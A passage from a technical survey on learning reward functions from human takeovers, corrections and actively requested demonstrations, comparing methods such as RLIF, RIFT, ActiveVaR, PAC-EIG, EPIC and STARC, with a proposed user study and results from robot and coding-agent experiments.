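Other tests used the single-action rule described earlier, in which the supervisor intervened when an action lost more than a threshold B. In Lunar Lander, B was 5, 3 or 1. RLIF did well at a low threshold and worse as it rose, while RIFT improved on the prior policy at every threshold. RIFT's advantage was greatest with a high threshold and a good prior. A higher threshold hurts RLIF because it leaves more bad behaviour uncorrected, and RLIF doesn't use the threshold to infer how bad each failure was.

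Pronovost and colleagues also made the supervisor less reliable. The table gives success rates from these tests.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stops 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Stops 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99 per cent of the steps that call for a stop | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Makes a false stop in about 99 per cent of full-length runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |

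Delay makes it harder to tell which action caused the stop. RLIF clearly failed with a 32-step delay, but its results varied too much between training runs to show a steady decline across the intermediate delays. Random misses hardly affected RIFT because they weaken the penalty for a bad action without removing it. But a supervisor who can never see a fault, as with the cabinet in the side room, gives no penalty for it at all. False stops did more damage than random misses because they cut runs short before the agent could learn from later states.

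Another test supports the explanation that RIFT gets its knowledge of the task from the prior. The researchers used a prior trained only to avoid interventions. This prior succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed its performance.

Pronovost and colleagues simulated all the supervisors, using either the values of an optimal policy or fixed rules, because it is difficult to control precisely when real people intervene. The delay test allows for slow reactions, but not for a person who responds to several steps of poor progress, as the participants studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to do. The stops also came without demonstrations. A person who took over near the ground and landed the craft would have shown the agent what the stops left out, so the results apply more to learning from the timing of takeovers than to learning from corrections.

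### Looking for faults that nobody corrected

#### Vary what coincided in training

The most direct way to check for a proxy goal is to search the recordings for features that always occurred together, change one at a time, and see whether the agent still does what the person wants. In CoinRun this means moving the coin, and in the robot's building it means moving the rug. The features tested should include circumstances that the reward model leaves out, such as the time of day or whether the supervisor is present.

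It can take a long time to distinguish the two rewards using ordinary tasks. If 1 per cent of tasks distinguish them, 100 randomly chosen tasks have a 37 per cent chance of including none of those. A deliberately changed task can distinguish them immediately, and if the agent fails it, the correction provides evidence about which reward is right.

#### Lower the tolerance on a sample

To find small but systematic losses, the person can apply a stricter tolerance to a random sample of tasks. In the charging example, the person would have flagged the loss of 0.04 on an ordinary delivery if ε had been 0.03 instead of 0.05. Using only a sample limits the extra work. The learner has to know which tolerance applied to each task, because it can infer from the person's silence only that the loss was within that tolerance.

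A lower tolerance also leaves less room for mistakes by the planner and the person. So before the learner uses such a small failure to change the reward, the person may need to repeat the correction, or the learner may need to move the cut back.

#### Audit some successes

To find faults that the person missed, someone has to examine runs that seemed acceptable. The agent's own uncertainty may be a poor guide to which runs to check. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could ask an expert for help when it was unsure what to do. The agent rarely asked when it encountered the misplaced coin, and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

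Asking the expert for help at random times worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. Results from a helper trained on the test levels support this. Given the raw image, it called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time with a coin in view and never without one. Given only the agent's internal features, it called more often without a coin than with one.

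A random sample of successful runs is a sensible default for audits. If the auditor finds no faults in 60 randomly chosen runs, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such runs contain a fault they would recognise. To catch what the supervisor missed, the auditor needs better information, such as a second camera, the robot's logs or more time. The person can also demonstrate some of these tasks from the same starting states, which gives the learner evidence about the agent's uncorrected choices.

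The audit should record whether the agent completed the task separately from how often a person took over, because a lander that never approaches the ground needs no takeovers but also never lands.

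## Choosing demonstrations before the agent fails

In active inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an agent works out where a demonstration would be most informative and asks for one there, without having to fail first. This can uncover some of the errors that never prompt a correction, because the agent can ask wherever it is unsure of the reward, even if its behaviour has satisfied the person so far.

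Most active methods use Bayesian IRL. They sample reward functions according to their current probabilities and predict how a Boltzmann-rational person would act under each one. They use these predictions to score every state where a demonstration could start, and differ mainly in the scoring criterion. The agent then requests a demonstration from the highest-scoring state, updates the probabilities and repeats the process.

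### Three early criteria

#### Uncertainty about the expert's action

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed asking where the expert's behaviour is hardest to predict. Each sampled reward implies some probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into K intervals and finds the share μ(k) of sampled rewards for which this probability falls in interval k. The score is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the actions A:

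H(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ μ(k) log μ(k), with the sum over all actions and intervals

The score is zero if every sampled reward implies the same behaviour, and high if the samples disagree.

In one test, the agent had to find the best of 21 positions on a line from −1 to 1. The true peak was at 0.15, and the first demonstrations covered only the three positions at each end. The algorithm then chose 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 for the next demonstrations, roughly as a person would by repeatedly halving the range. Melo and Lopes later developed an active method based on binary search in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013).

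The benefit of active queries depends on what the agent already knows about the form of the reward. On a 15×15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, active queries needed about a third as many samples as random ones. On a 10×10 grid where every cell had its own unrelated reward, they had no clear advantage. Lopes and colleagues explain that when rewards are unrelated, one answer reveals little about what to do in other states, so no method of choosing queries can help much.

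The criterion can also waste queries when the agent only needs to act well. Suppose the delivery robot thinks the rug is equally likely to be worth −5 or 0. On the training plan, the hall is the right choice either way, but the criterion still gives the dock a high score because an owner with β = 5 would make fewer mistakes there if the rug were worth −5 than if it were worth 0.

Bajgar and colleagues construct an example in which the criterion selects a state where the best action is known over one where it isn't. Their calculation counts every distinct probability separately. With the ten intervals they use in their experiments, the criterion would not fail on this example, because both probabilities in the first state are above 0.999 and so fall in the same interval. It would fail with a noisier expert, for instance if β were 0.2 instead of 2.

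#### High-quantile regret

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask where the agent's current policy could do badly. Their method, ActiveVaR, finds the most probable reward and the best policy π for it. For each sampled reward r and starting state s, it then calculates the regret

V∗(s) − V(s), where V∗ is the value of the best policy for r and V is the value of π under r

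ActiveVaR scores each state by a high quantile of its regrets, such as the 95th percentile. The agent stops asking for demonstrations when no state scores above a chosen tolerance. Amin and colleagues use the same kind of regret to define a failure, but in their method a person judges it after the agent has proposed a policy, while ActiveVaR predicts it from the agent's beliefs.

ActiveVaR avoids queries about differences that can't affect behaviour. In one of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, the rewards for blue and yellow cells were uncertain, but the agent could not avoid blue from any of the rightmost states. For the second demonstration, Lopes and colleagues' method selected a state next to a blue cell, whereas ActiveVaR selected one next to a yellow cell. In another grid world, random queries took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

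Brown and colleagues also tested the method on setting a table, where a robot had to learn to put a vase in the centre or a spoon in a bowl. The robot chose new arrangements of the other objects and asked where the item should go. Active queries led to smaller placement errors than random ones, and the 95th-percentile estimate was a reliable upper limit on the actual worst error. The answers came from simulated demonstrators who behaved as the model assumes, so the test doesn't show that the limit holds for people.

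ActiveVaR may select a state too early in a task, because the regret from a state includes the consequences of later mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues describe a choice worth +2 or −2 that leads to a second choice worth +10 or −10, where the agent doesn't know which action gives which reward. If γ = 0.9 and values are not normalised, the agent can lose 22 from the first state (4 + 0.9 × 20) and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR selects the first. A demonstration of the correct first action reduces the expected regret, averaged over the two starting states, from 10.5 to 9.5. Demonstrating the correct second action instead would have reduced it to 1. In this example, the problem disappears if the person continues to the end of the task, since a demonstration from the first state then includes both choices.

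#### Action entropy along a trajectory

Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a criterion in 2023 for requesting whole trajectories. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the algorithm averages the expert's predicted action probabilities over the sampled rewards and calculates the entropy of the result in each state. It then scores each starting state by the expected total entropy along the trajectory.

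An expert's action can be hard to predict because the agent does not know the reward, or because several actions are equally good and the expert chooses among them at random. A demonstration can help only in the first case, but a criterion based on how hard the action is to predict counts both.

Bajgar and colleagues show the consequences in a grid world with a "jail". *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper on the same problem, describes a 6×6 grid with a goal worth 100 and ordinary cells worth −1. Water, mud and lava cells have unknown rewards between −100 and 0. The jail is the bottom-left cell. It has a negative reward, and an agent that enters it can never leave.

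The agent has five actions, and in the jail they all have the same result. A Boltzmann-rational expert therefore takes each one a fifth of the time, whatever the rewards of water, mud and lava. This gives an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, which is the maximum for five actions. The expert stays in the jail, so every later step adds another 2.32 bits, and no other starting state can score higher. The agent requests a demonstration from the jail and learns nothing from it. Its beliefs and scores stay the same, so it makes the same request again, and in the experiments it never requested a demonstration from any other state.

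### Two criteria that measure information

The remedy is to subtract the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the reward. The *expected information gain* (EIG) does this. For a demonstration τ and a reward r,

I(τ; r) = H(τ) − E[H(τ | r)]

where H is entropy and the expectation is over the rewards that the agent considers possible. In the jail the two terms are equal, so the score is zero. Bajgar and colleagues give two criteria of this kind, one for learning the reward and one for acting well.

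#### Reward-EIG

Reward-EIG scores a starting state s₀ by how much a demonstration from there should reveal about the reward, given the data D so far:

Reward-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀, D)

To estimate the score, the algorithm samples a reward, simulates a demonstration under it, and compares the demonstration's probability under that reward with its average probability under all the rewards. The score is the average difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. A demonstration scores well if it would be typical under one plausible reward and unusual under others.

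#### PAC-EIG

The other criterion seeks a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), which means that its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, according to the agent's beliefs. For every state s and alternative action a, the algorithm compares a with the agent's own action π(s):

gap(s, a) = max{0, Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(s, π(s))}

It then gives the agent's action one of three labels relative to a:

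- correct, if the gap is 0
- approximately correct, if the gap is above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε
- not correct, if the gap is (1 − γ)ε or more

If E is the complete list of labels, the score is

PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D)

The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because small losses add up, as they did for the robot waiting in the hall. Keeping every gap below (1 − γ)ε keeps the total loss below ε.

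PAC-EIG must also compare the agent's action with each alternative separately. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth 50 and −100, but the agent doesn't know which of those two is worth 50. It chooses the action worth 0, so its regret is certain to be 50. A criterion that measured information about the size of the regret would give this state a score of zero, because the regret is already known. PAC-EIG gives it a positive score because the agent doesn't know which alternative is better.

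#### Why the two aims part

The table compares all five criteria for a single choice by the owner. The rug is again worth −5 or 0 with equal probability, and β = 5. The scores in each row are calculated as if that row's plan were the robot's only task. On the rearranged plan, the robot currently crosses the rug. Regret is in the normalised units used for the robot, and the other scores are in bits.

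| Where the robot asks | Lopes and colleagues | 95th-percentile regret | Action entropy | PAC-EIG | Reward-EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, training plan | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Dock, rearranged plan | 1 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jail with five equivalent actions | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |

On the training plan, the robot already knows that the hall is better, so more demonstrations can't reduce its regret, but the owner's error rate can still reveal how much the owner dislikes the rug. On the rearranged plan, the right route depends on the rug's reward, so information about that reward can also reduce the robot's regret.

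The separation depends on which tasks the robot has to do. If it had to work on both plans, PAC-EIG would give the training plan 0.13 bits too, since anything the robot learned about the rug there would help it choose a route on the other plan. A robot that could choose where to ask for demonstrations would still ask on the rearranged plan. If the rug is worth −5, about six demonstrations there would typically make the robot 95 per cent sure of that value, compared with about nine on the training plan.

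#### The guarantee

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG can't get stuck the way action entropy does in the jail. If no policy meets the PAC condition, there is a state where the agent's action has a real chance of being worse than some alternative by at least (1 − γ)ε. The agent chooses the action most likely to be best, so its action also has a reasonable chance of being right. A Boltzmann-rational expert would behave differently in these two cases, so watching the expert there provides at least a minimum amount of information. The agent starts with finite uncertainty about the labels, so it must eventually meet the condition.

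With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

4 ln 3 · |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent knows the transition probabilities and β, and that the expert is Boltzmann-rational. The condition also concerns the agent's beliefs, so it guarantees good behaviour only to the extent that the prior is sound.

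The bound is extremely loose. For a 10×10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about nine trillion demonstrations. In an experiment with these values, a variant of PAC-EIG met the condition within 50 queries, each for one action. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. Its main use is to show that learning continues until the agent meets the condition.

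#### Results in grid worlds

Bajgar and colleagues tested the criteria on 16 random instances of each environment, with simulated experts whose behavior fit the model. In the jail world, both information criteria led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in every instance.

The 10×10 grid had a separate random reward in every cell but only two possible starting states, so much of the grid hardly mattered for behaviour. The most successful variant multiplied each state's gap by the discounted time the agent would spend there, and it reached zero regret by the 50th query. Plain PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR all had higher regret and performed similarly to one another, which suggests that the weighting was responsible for the improvement.

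On an 8×8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, Reward-EIG and the regret-based criteria did about equally well at learning the reward and at acting, and ActiveVaR roughly matched them. Action entropy stopped producing significant improvements after about 50 queries. The case for the newer criteria over ActiveVaR is therefore strongest when only part of the environment matters, or when someone needs the guarantee.

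#### Choosing the environment as well

Villin and colleagues apply a similar idea to choosing an environment's transition probabilities, for example by varying the friction of an object or the road conditions in a driving simulator. An environment scores highly if its optimal policy is sensitive to aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations revealed little about. As in repeated IRL where the learner chooses the tasks, changing the environment can resolve ambiguities that no starting state in the original environment could.

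The scores depend on the current reward estimate, which is unreliable at first, so the algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then chooses by score. After n rounds, the worst loss across these environments is at most of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward.

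### Asking for a critique instead

An agent can also choose an informative attempt, show it to the person, and ask which parts were good. Cui and Niekum developed a method for this, called ARC, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018). The person marks the points where the behaviour changes from good to bad or back, and labels each segment. ARC therefore combines an active query with a judgement similar to a correction. The person only has to recognise good behaviour, so the method suits someone who can't operate the robot or is helping remotely.

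ARC generates candidate trajectories from policies that are optimal for different sampled reward functions, so the trajectories are coherent enough for a person to judge. For each one, it estimates how much the likely labels would change its probability distribution over reward functions, then shows the person the trajectory with the largest expected change.

In tests on 8×8 grids, a trajectory of eight actions needed about two segmentation points on average but produced eight labels. Cui and Niekum compared ARC with the method of Lopes and colleagues, in which the expert demonstrated eight separate actions per round. With 48 features, ARC learned more slowly per round at first but gradually caught up. It did better per unit of effort, counting each segmentation point, label or demonstrated action as one unit. That measure excludes the time a person spends watching, and simulated experts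 provided all the labels. Incorrect labels made the learned policy worse, but with 40 per cent noise, lowering the algorithm's confidence in each label improved the results.

ARC's model of labels has a flaw when several actions are equally good. It uses the Boltzmann probability of an action as the probability that the person calls it good. With two equally good actions, that probability is one half for each, although a careful person would always call both good.

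ARC is also slow. Brown and colleagues report that it took about 866 seconds to choose each query on an 8×8 grid. They made a faster version by running the agent's current policy from the state with the highest regret score and asking for a critique of the resulting trajectory. This version chose each query in a fraction of a second, but each query reduced the loss by less.

### How active queries compare with waiting for failures

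None of these experiments included a method that waits for failures, so the comparison has to rest on what each approach requires.

#### Cost

With active queries, nobody has to watch the agent's ordinary work, but someone has to put the robot and whatever it is working on into the requested state. That is easy in a simulator and may be impractical in a warehouse. People may also find it hard to name the best action in an isolated situation, which is one reason to ask for whole trajectories. In workshop experiments, Bajgar and colleagues found that a trajectory was more informative than a single action but less informative than the same number of separately chosen actions. Trajectories are therefore worthwhile if setting up each query takes much longer than demonstrating another step.

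The calculations can also take a lot of computation. On a 100-state grid, the basic method of Lopes and colleagues solved about 12,000 planning problems to estimate the probabilities of different rewards, though a local approximation solved only about 70. Deciding where to start a correction after a failure doesn't require this calculation.

#### Safety

A failure can do harm, such as a car hitting someone, and an active learner may ask about the situation before the failure happens. Brown and colleagues found that as they gave a simulated driver more initial demonstrations, it asked more about rarer states and cases the demonstrations had not covered. ActiveVaR's stopping rule also estimates the remaining risk, whereas an absence of failures may only mean the tasks were easy.

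#### Dependence on the prior

An active learner can ask only about possibilities that its prior includes. Suppose the owner minds carpet crossings only on rainy days, but the reward model has no feature for the weather. The robot then has no uncertainty about the weather's effect, so none of the criteria would lead it to request a demonstration because it is raining. An owner who sees it cross the carpet with wet wheels will object even though the model has no weather feature.

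Reward-EIG can find errors that the prior includes but the tasks don't expose. A robot that had never failed on the training plan would have no corrections about the rug, but Reward-EIG would still lead it to ask.

#### A wrong model of the person

An active learner uses its model of the person both to choose queries and to interpret the answers, so an error in the model can affect both. Suppose the rug is worth −5 to an owner with β = 5, but the robot assumes β = 50. On the rearranged plan, this owner crosses the rug by mistake about 11 per cent of the time. If the robot initially considers rewards of 0 and −5 equally likely, seeing one such mistake will lead it to conclude that 0 is about 800 million times as likely as −5.

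The regret and information criteria would then give another query there a score close to zero, and ActiveVaR's stopping rule would end the queries. A robot that relied only on active queries would keep crossing the rug. An owner who saw this would correct it again, even though the robot was confident. Five correct demonstrations in a row would reverse the odds.

Failure-based learning would misinterpret the same mistake just as badly. Its advantage is that the person decides when another demonstration is needed, rather than the robot's model.

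### Using both

The two approaches miss different errors, so combining them makes sense. The person can first give a few full demonstrations from varied starting states, since the scores are unreliable until the agent has a rough estimate of the reward. The agent then attempts its ordinary tasks, and the person corrects failures as they occur, beginning from the state where the agent erred.

The rest of the budget can go to demonstrations from informative starting states. If the aim is to recover the reward, Reward-EIG is the natural criterion for choosing those states. If the agent only has to perform a known set of tasks, PAC-EIG weighted by the time spent in each state is a better choice, or ActiveVaR if simplicity matters more than the guarantee. When some requests take much longer than others, dividing each score by the time the person would need, including the time to set up the state,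 ranks them more fairly.

An agent can also choose when to ask. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) describes EARLY, a method for ordinary reinforcement learning in which the agent uses its uncertainty about whole trajectories to decide when to ask for a demonstration and which one to request. A delivery robot could similarly wait to ask until its uncertainty is high and its owner is available.

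Both kinds of recording can go into one data set if the algorithm scores each choice under a policy for the whole task, which it should do with targeted demonstrations anyway. Some demonstrations should still start from randomly chosen states, and some successful runs should be audited, because every criterion for choosing demonstrations depends on the model it is meant to improve.

Failures also provide a check on the active learner. Before each attempt, the agent can record the 95th percentile of its predicted regret. If the person then reports a failure where this figure was well below the tolerance, the agent was confident but wrong. One such failure may be bad luck, but several suggest a missing feature, a faulty planner or a wrong model of the person. It is better to look for the cause before making more queries that depend on the same model.

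## Comparing targeted with full demonstrations fairly

A fair comparison would give both procedures the same amount of the person's time, then examine the learned reward as well as the agent's behaviour. None of the experiments described so far did both. For example, in their 2018 grid-world experiments, Pan and colleagues counted only the demonstrated steps and measured only how quickly the agent reached its destination.

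### Counting the person's time

Suppose a delivery takes 60 seconds and resetting the building takes 15, so a full demonstration costs the owner 75 seconds. A targeted demonstration takes only 20 seconds, plus 5 to take control, but the owner first has to watch deliveries until one fails. If a share f of deliveries fail, each correction costs on average

75/f + 25 seconds

Each correction takes 175 seconds of the owner's time when half the deliveries fail and 775 seconds when one in ten does. Although a correction requires only a third as much demonstrating as a full demonstration, it takes more than twice as much of the owner's total time at first and about ten times as much once the robot has improved. A correction has to be that much more informative than a full demonstration to be worth collecting.

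The watching time depends on how supervision is arranged. An owner who could watch four robots at once would spend about 85 seconds per correction when half the deliveries fail, but might miss more faults. The budget should also cover the initial demonstrations, naming subgoals, answering false alarms and learning the controls. The human intervention rate that Lin and colleagues report leaves out supervision. Their system needed very few interventions, but someone still has to be available to take over for safety.

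### Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the policy can do badly because training failed, even when the reward is good. It may also do well on a bad reward if the test never exposes the error, as when the delivery robot's reward gave the rug a value of zero but the robot still took the hall.

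Comparing the two rewards directly avoids these problems, but subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Doubling a reward changes its values but not how it ranks policies. Skalse and Abate also object that almost identical rewards can rank policies in opposite orders, as a reward with very small values and its negative do.

The table shows the problem for the delivery robot, whose true reward is −5 for the rug, 1 for the desk and 0 elsewhere. The raw difference is the square root of the summed squared errors over the five states. The robot can also wait in the hall forever.

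| Learned reward (0 elsewhere) | Raw difference | EPIC distance | Regret, training plan | Regret, rearranged plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug −10, desk 2 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rug 0, desk 1 | 5.0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Rug −2, desk 1 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Rug −5, desk −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The doubled reward scores worst by raw difference, even though it causes no regret on these plans. The reward in the last row scores best, but the robot never delivers anything under it.

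#### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes potential shaping. It replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. Any shaping term cancels out of this expression. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation ignores scale and constants, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The robot's reward depends only on the state it enters, so the adjustment just subtracts a constant, and EPIC compares the two lists of five rewards.

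The last row of the table shows why nobody should report EPIC alone. The large penalty for the rug dominates the correlation, so a wrong sign at the desk hardly affects it. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret proportional to the EPIC distance. It holds even when the dynamics change, provided the chosen transitions cover those the agent will make. But the limit can be very loose. For the last row, with two actions and equal weight on every combination of state, action and next state, the limit is above 1,800, while the actual regret in the same units is 9.

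*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the values may be inaccurate. This matters particularly for targeted demonstrations, because a reward fitted mainly to the difficult parts of a task has more such transitions.

#### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that take the environment's dynamics into account. One version replaces the reward with

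c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

where S′ is the next state and V is the value, without the factor (1 − γ), of some fixed policy under R. The result is how much better it is to take action a once than to follow the fixed policy throughout. The method then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two.

Skalse and Abate's results on misspecification use a STARC distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. A STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret in its environment, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, up to constant factors. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

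However, a STARC distance applies to only one environment. Suppose the robot can't wait and only chooses between the two routes. On the training plan, the reward with a rug value of 0 ranks the routes correctly, so its STARC distance from the true reward is 0. On the rearranged plan, it ranks them in the wrong order, and the distance is 1, the maximum. Anyone using STARC to judge transfer therefore has to calculate it on the new plans too.

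The numbers also need reference points. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it. The correct distance was 0, but sampling noise produced an estimate of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. A random reward scored 1.38 and the negative of the true reward scored 1.71, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly despite being inaccurate. For the version scaled from 0 to 1, Skalse and Abate say that almost all rewards are about 0.5 apart, whereas two adjusted rewards at right angles would be about 0.7 apart. Including a shaped copy and a random reward in the same test shows which distances count as good or useless there.

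Neither distance changes when the learned reward has the wrong scale, which matters when tasks add rewards of their own. If a task on the rearranged plan gives a bonus of 6 for a step on the rug, the owner would now want the robot to cross it. A robot that has learned the doubled reward still goes through the hall and loses 0.19, even though its EPIC and STARC distances are zero. Adding the task's reward to both the true and the learned reward before comparing them fixes this.

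### A small test

A simulated delivery game would be enough for a first test. Twenty-four people would each spend three separate hours on it, one per procedure, in three buildings of similar difficulty. Four people would follow each of the six possible orders of the procedures, so that practice doesn't favour any procedure.

| Procedure | What the person does during the hour |
|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | Performs whole deliveries from random starting points |
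| Targeted demonstrations | Watches the agent and corrects each failure from the state where it erred |
| Random takeovers | Watches the agent and takes over at moments the computer picks |

Everything counts towards the hour, including resets and an initial full demonstration. Targeted demonstrations may have two advantages, since they start in states the agent reaches and they start where something has gone wrong. The random takeovers separate the two because they have only the first.

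The experimenters write the true reward, explain it to the participants and pay them according to it. The reward should include a penalty that conflicts with speed, like the one for the rug, and another that changes the best route only in the held-out buildings. People may not follow the rule exactly, so the experimenters should also run the test with a simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. If targeted demonstrations work for the simulated demonstrator but not for people, the problem is probably how people correct the agent.

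The same algorithm fits a reward to the targeted and the full demonstrations, scoring each choice under a policy for the whole task. Each fit starts from scratch and runs until the reward stops changing. The algorithm estimates the person's precision separately for takeovers and ordinary demonstrations, because people seem to perform worse in takeovers in the Q-OIL data. The experimenters run it once with demonstrations alone and once with failures and silence included, and the difference shows how much these add.

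After 15, 30 and 60 minutes, the experimenters test the learned reward on four groups of new tasks, which they have fixed in advance:

- new starting points
- new destinations
- rearranged buildings
- tasks that add a known reward

An exact planner finds the best policy for each learned reward, so planning errors can't affect the result. The experimenters report the average and worst regret for each group, and the reward distance in each building.

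Researchers also have to decide beforehand how large a difference in regret matters, say 0.05. With 24 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference between two procedures extends about 0.42 standard deviations each way. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across people, the interval extends about 0.04 each way, which is just narrow enough to show that two equally good procedures are within 0.05 of each other.

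| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Targeted demonstrations come within 0.05 of full ones, or beat them, on all four groups, with no larger reward distance | They recover the reward as well as full demonstrations |
| They do so only for new starting points | They teach the task but not the reward |
| Full demonstrations give a smaller reward distance, but regret is the same everywhere | Full demonstrations reveal more, but these tasks don't need it |
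| Random takeovers match targeted demonstrations, and both beat full ones | Starting in the agent's own states helps, and waiting for failures adds little |

The result would apply to agents with a similar failure rate. An hour of targeted demonstrations would be much less productive with an agent that rarely fails, so the experimenters should repeat the test with a better initial agent before generalising.

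### Human takeovers against full demonstrations on real robots

The closest comparison based on human effort is in *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a policy rather than a reward function. A person watches a two-armed robot and takes over when failure seems imminent. They move the robot back to a familiar state, then complete the current subtask, after which the run ends. The robot learns to imitate recordings of these interventions, along with the initial full demonstrations and its own unassisted successes.

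The robot succeeded in hanging a shirt on a hanger 78.3 per cent of the time with 5 hours of data. Hu and colleagues compare this with other groups' results of 75 per cent after about 89 hours of full demonstrations and about 64 per cent after 116 hours. These groups used different robots and models, so we can't attribute the gap to the takeovers alone. With 60 test runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new robot's success rate is also wide, from about 66 to 87 per cent.

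Hu and colleagues' own comparison is more informative. They also collected more full demonstrations on the same robot, though only for the shirt task because of the cost. Takeovers matched the performance of full demonstrations with at most half as much human-collected data. Ordinary corrections, without first moving the robot back, also beat full demonstrations at equal amounts of data. One reason may be that full demonstrations rarely show a recovery. Hu and colleagues found recoveries in only 3.68 per cent of the recordings they sampled from DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations.

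The way human effort is counted favours takeovers, however. According to the published algorithm, a run counts towards the human budget only if the person takes over. A run that succeeds unaided adds nothing to the budget, even if the person watched it, and the whole run joins the training data. Suppose the robot succeeds in three of four one-minute runs. The person has watched for four minutes, but only about one minute counts towards the budget. A twofold advantage in recorded data could therefore disappear when measured in hours of human time, particularly in later rounds.

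The measure of success also leaves out speed. In a simulated assembly task, the robot trained on recoveries had the longest successful runs, because it retried after mistakes. If the true reward penalized time, its advantage would be smaller.

In these recordings, the person undoes progress by moving the robot back to a familiar state, because the robot is more likely to succeed from there. An algorithm that treated the whole recording as good behaviour under the task reward might learn a reward that favours undoing progress. To avoid this, it could fit the reward to the second part only, or model the person as choosing actions with the robot's limited skill in mind.

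### Random takeovers in coding agents

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the random-takeover procedure, with a language model in place of the person. A weaker model, the student, starts to fix a bug in a software project. At a random turn between 0 and 30, a stronger model, the expert, takes over and finishes the job. The expert isn't told that another model did the earlier work. The student then trains on the expert's turns from the runs that pass the project's tests.

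In the main experiment, the student had 32 billion parameters and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how many problems each version solved out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

| Extra training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full runs | 40.0% |

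The mixture of 1,922 runs did better than 3,000 full runs. The gap was three points, or 15 problems, which could be partly chance, but a smaller student also gained more from corrections than from full runs. Early experiments found that a mixture worked better than either kind alone. This suggests adding a mixed procedure to the test with people if the budget allows, since an hour may be best spent on some of each kind.

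The timing of the expert's takeover made only a small difference. Lauffer and colleagues grouped the corrections by the turn at which the expert took over, then trained on equal numbers from each group, with the same number of full runs added. Takeovers in turns 0 to 6 led to 31 per cent, turns 7 to 15 to 32.4 per cent, and turns 16 to 30 to 32.6 per cent. The slight rise may be because later takeovers start from states that differ more from the expert's. In a separate measurement, the difference between student and expert runs increased sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30.

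The choice of which turns the student learned from mattered more. When training also included the student's own turns before the takeover, the result fell from 40 to 31.8 per cent, almost the same as without training. All these runs had eventually passed the tests, so passing was no evidence that the early turns were worth copying.

This experiment also trained only a policy. Random takeovers would simplify reward learning in one respect, because their timing doesn't depend on what the expert likes or notices, so the learner needs no model of why the expert intervened. But they provide no failure margins, and the learner can't infer anything about the agent's behavior when the expert doesn't take over. Since the takeovers aren't concentrated on failures, the experiment supports correcting an agent from states it reaches itself, but not waiting until it fails.

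### Corrections that programs generate

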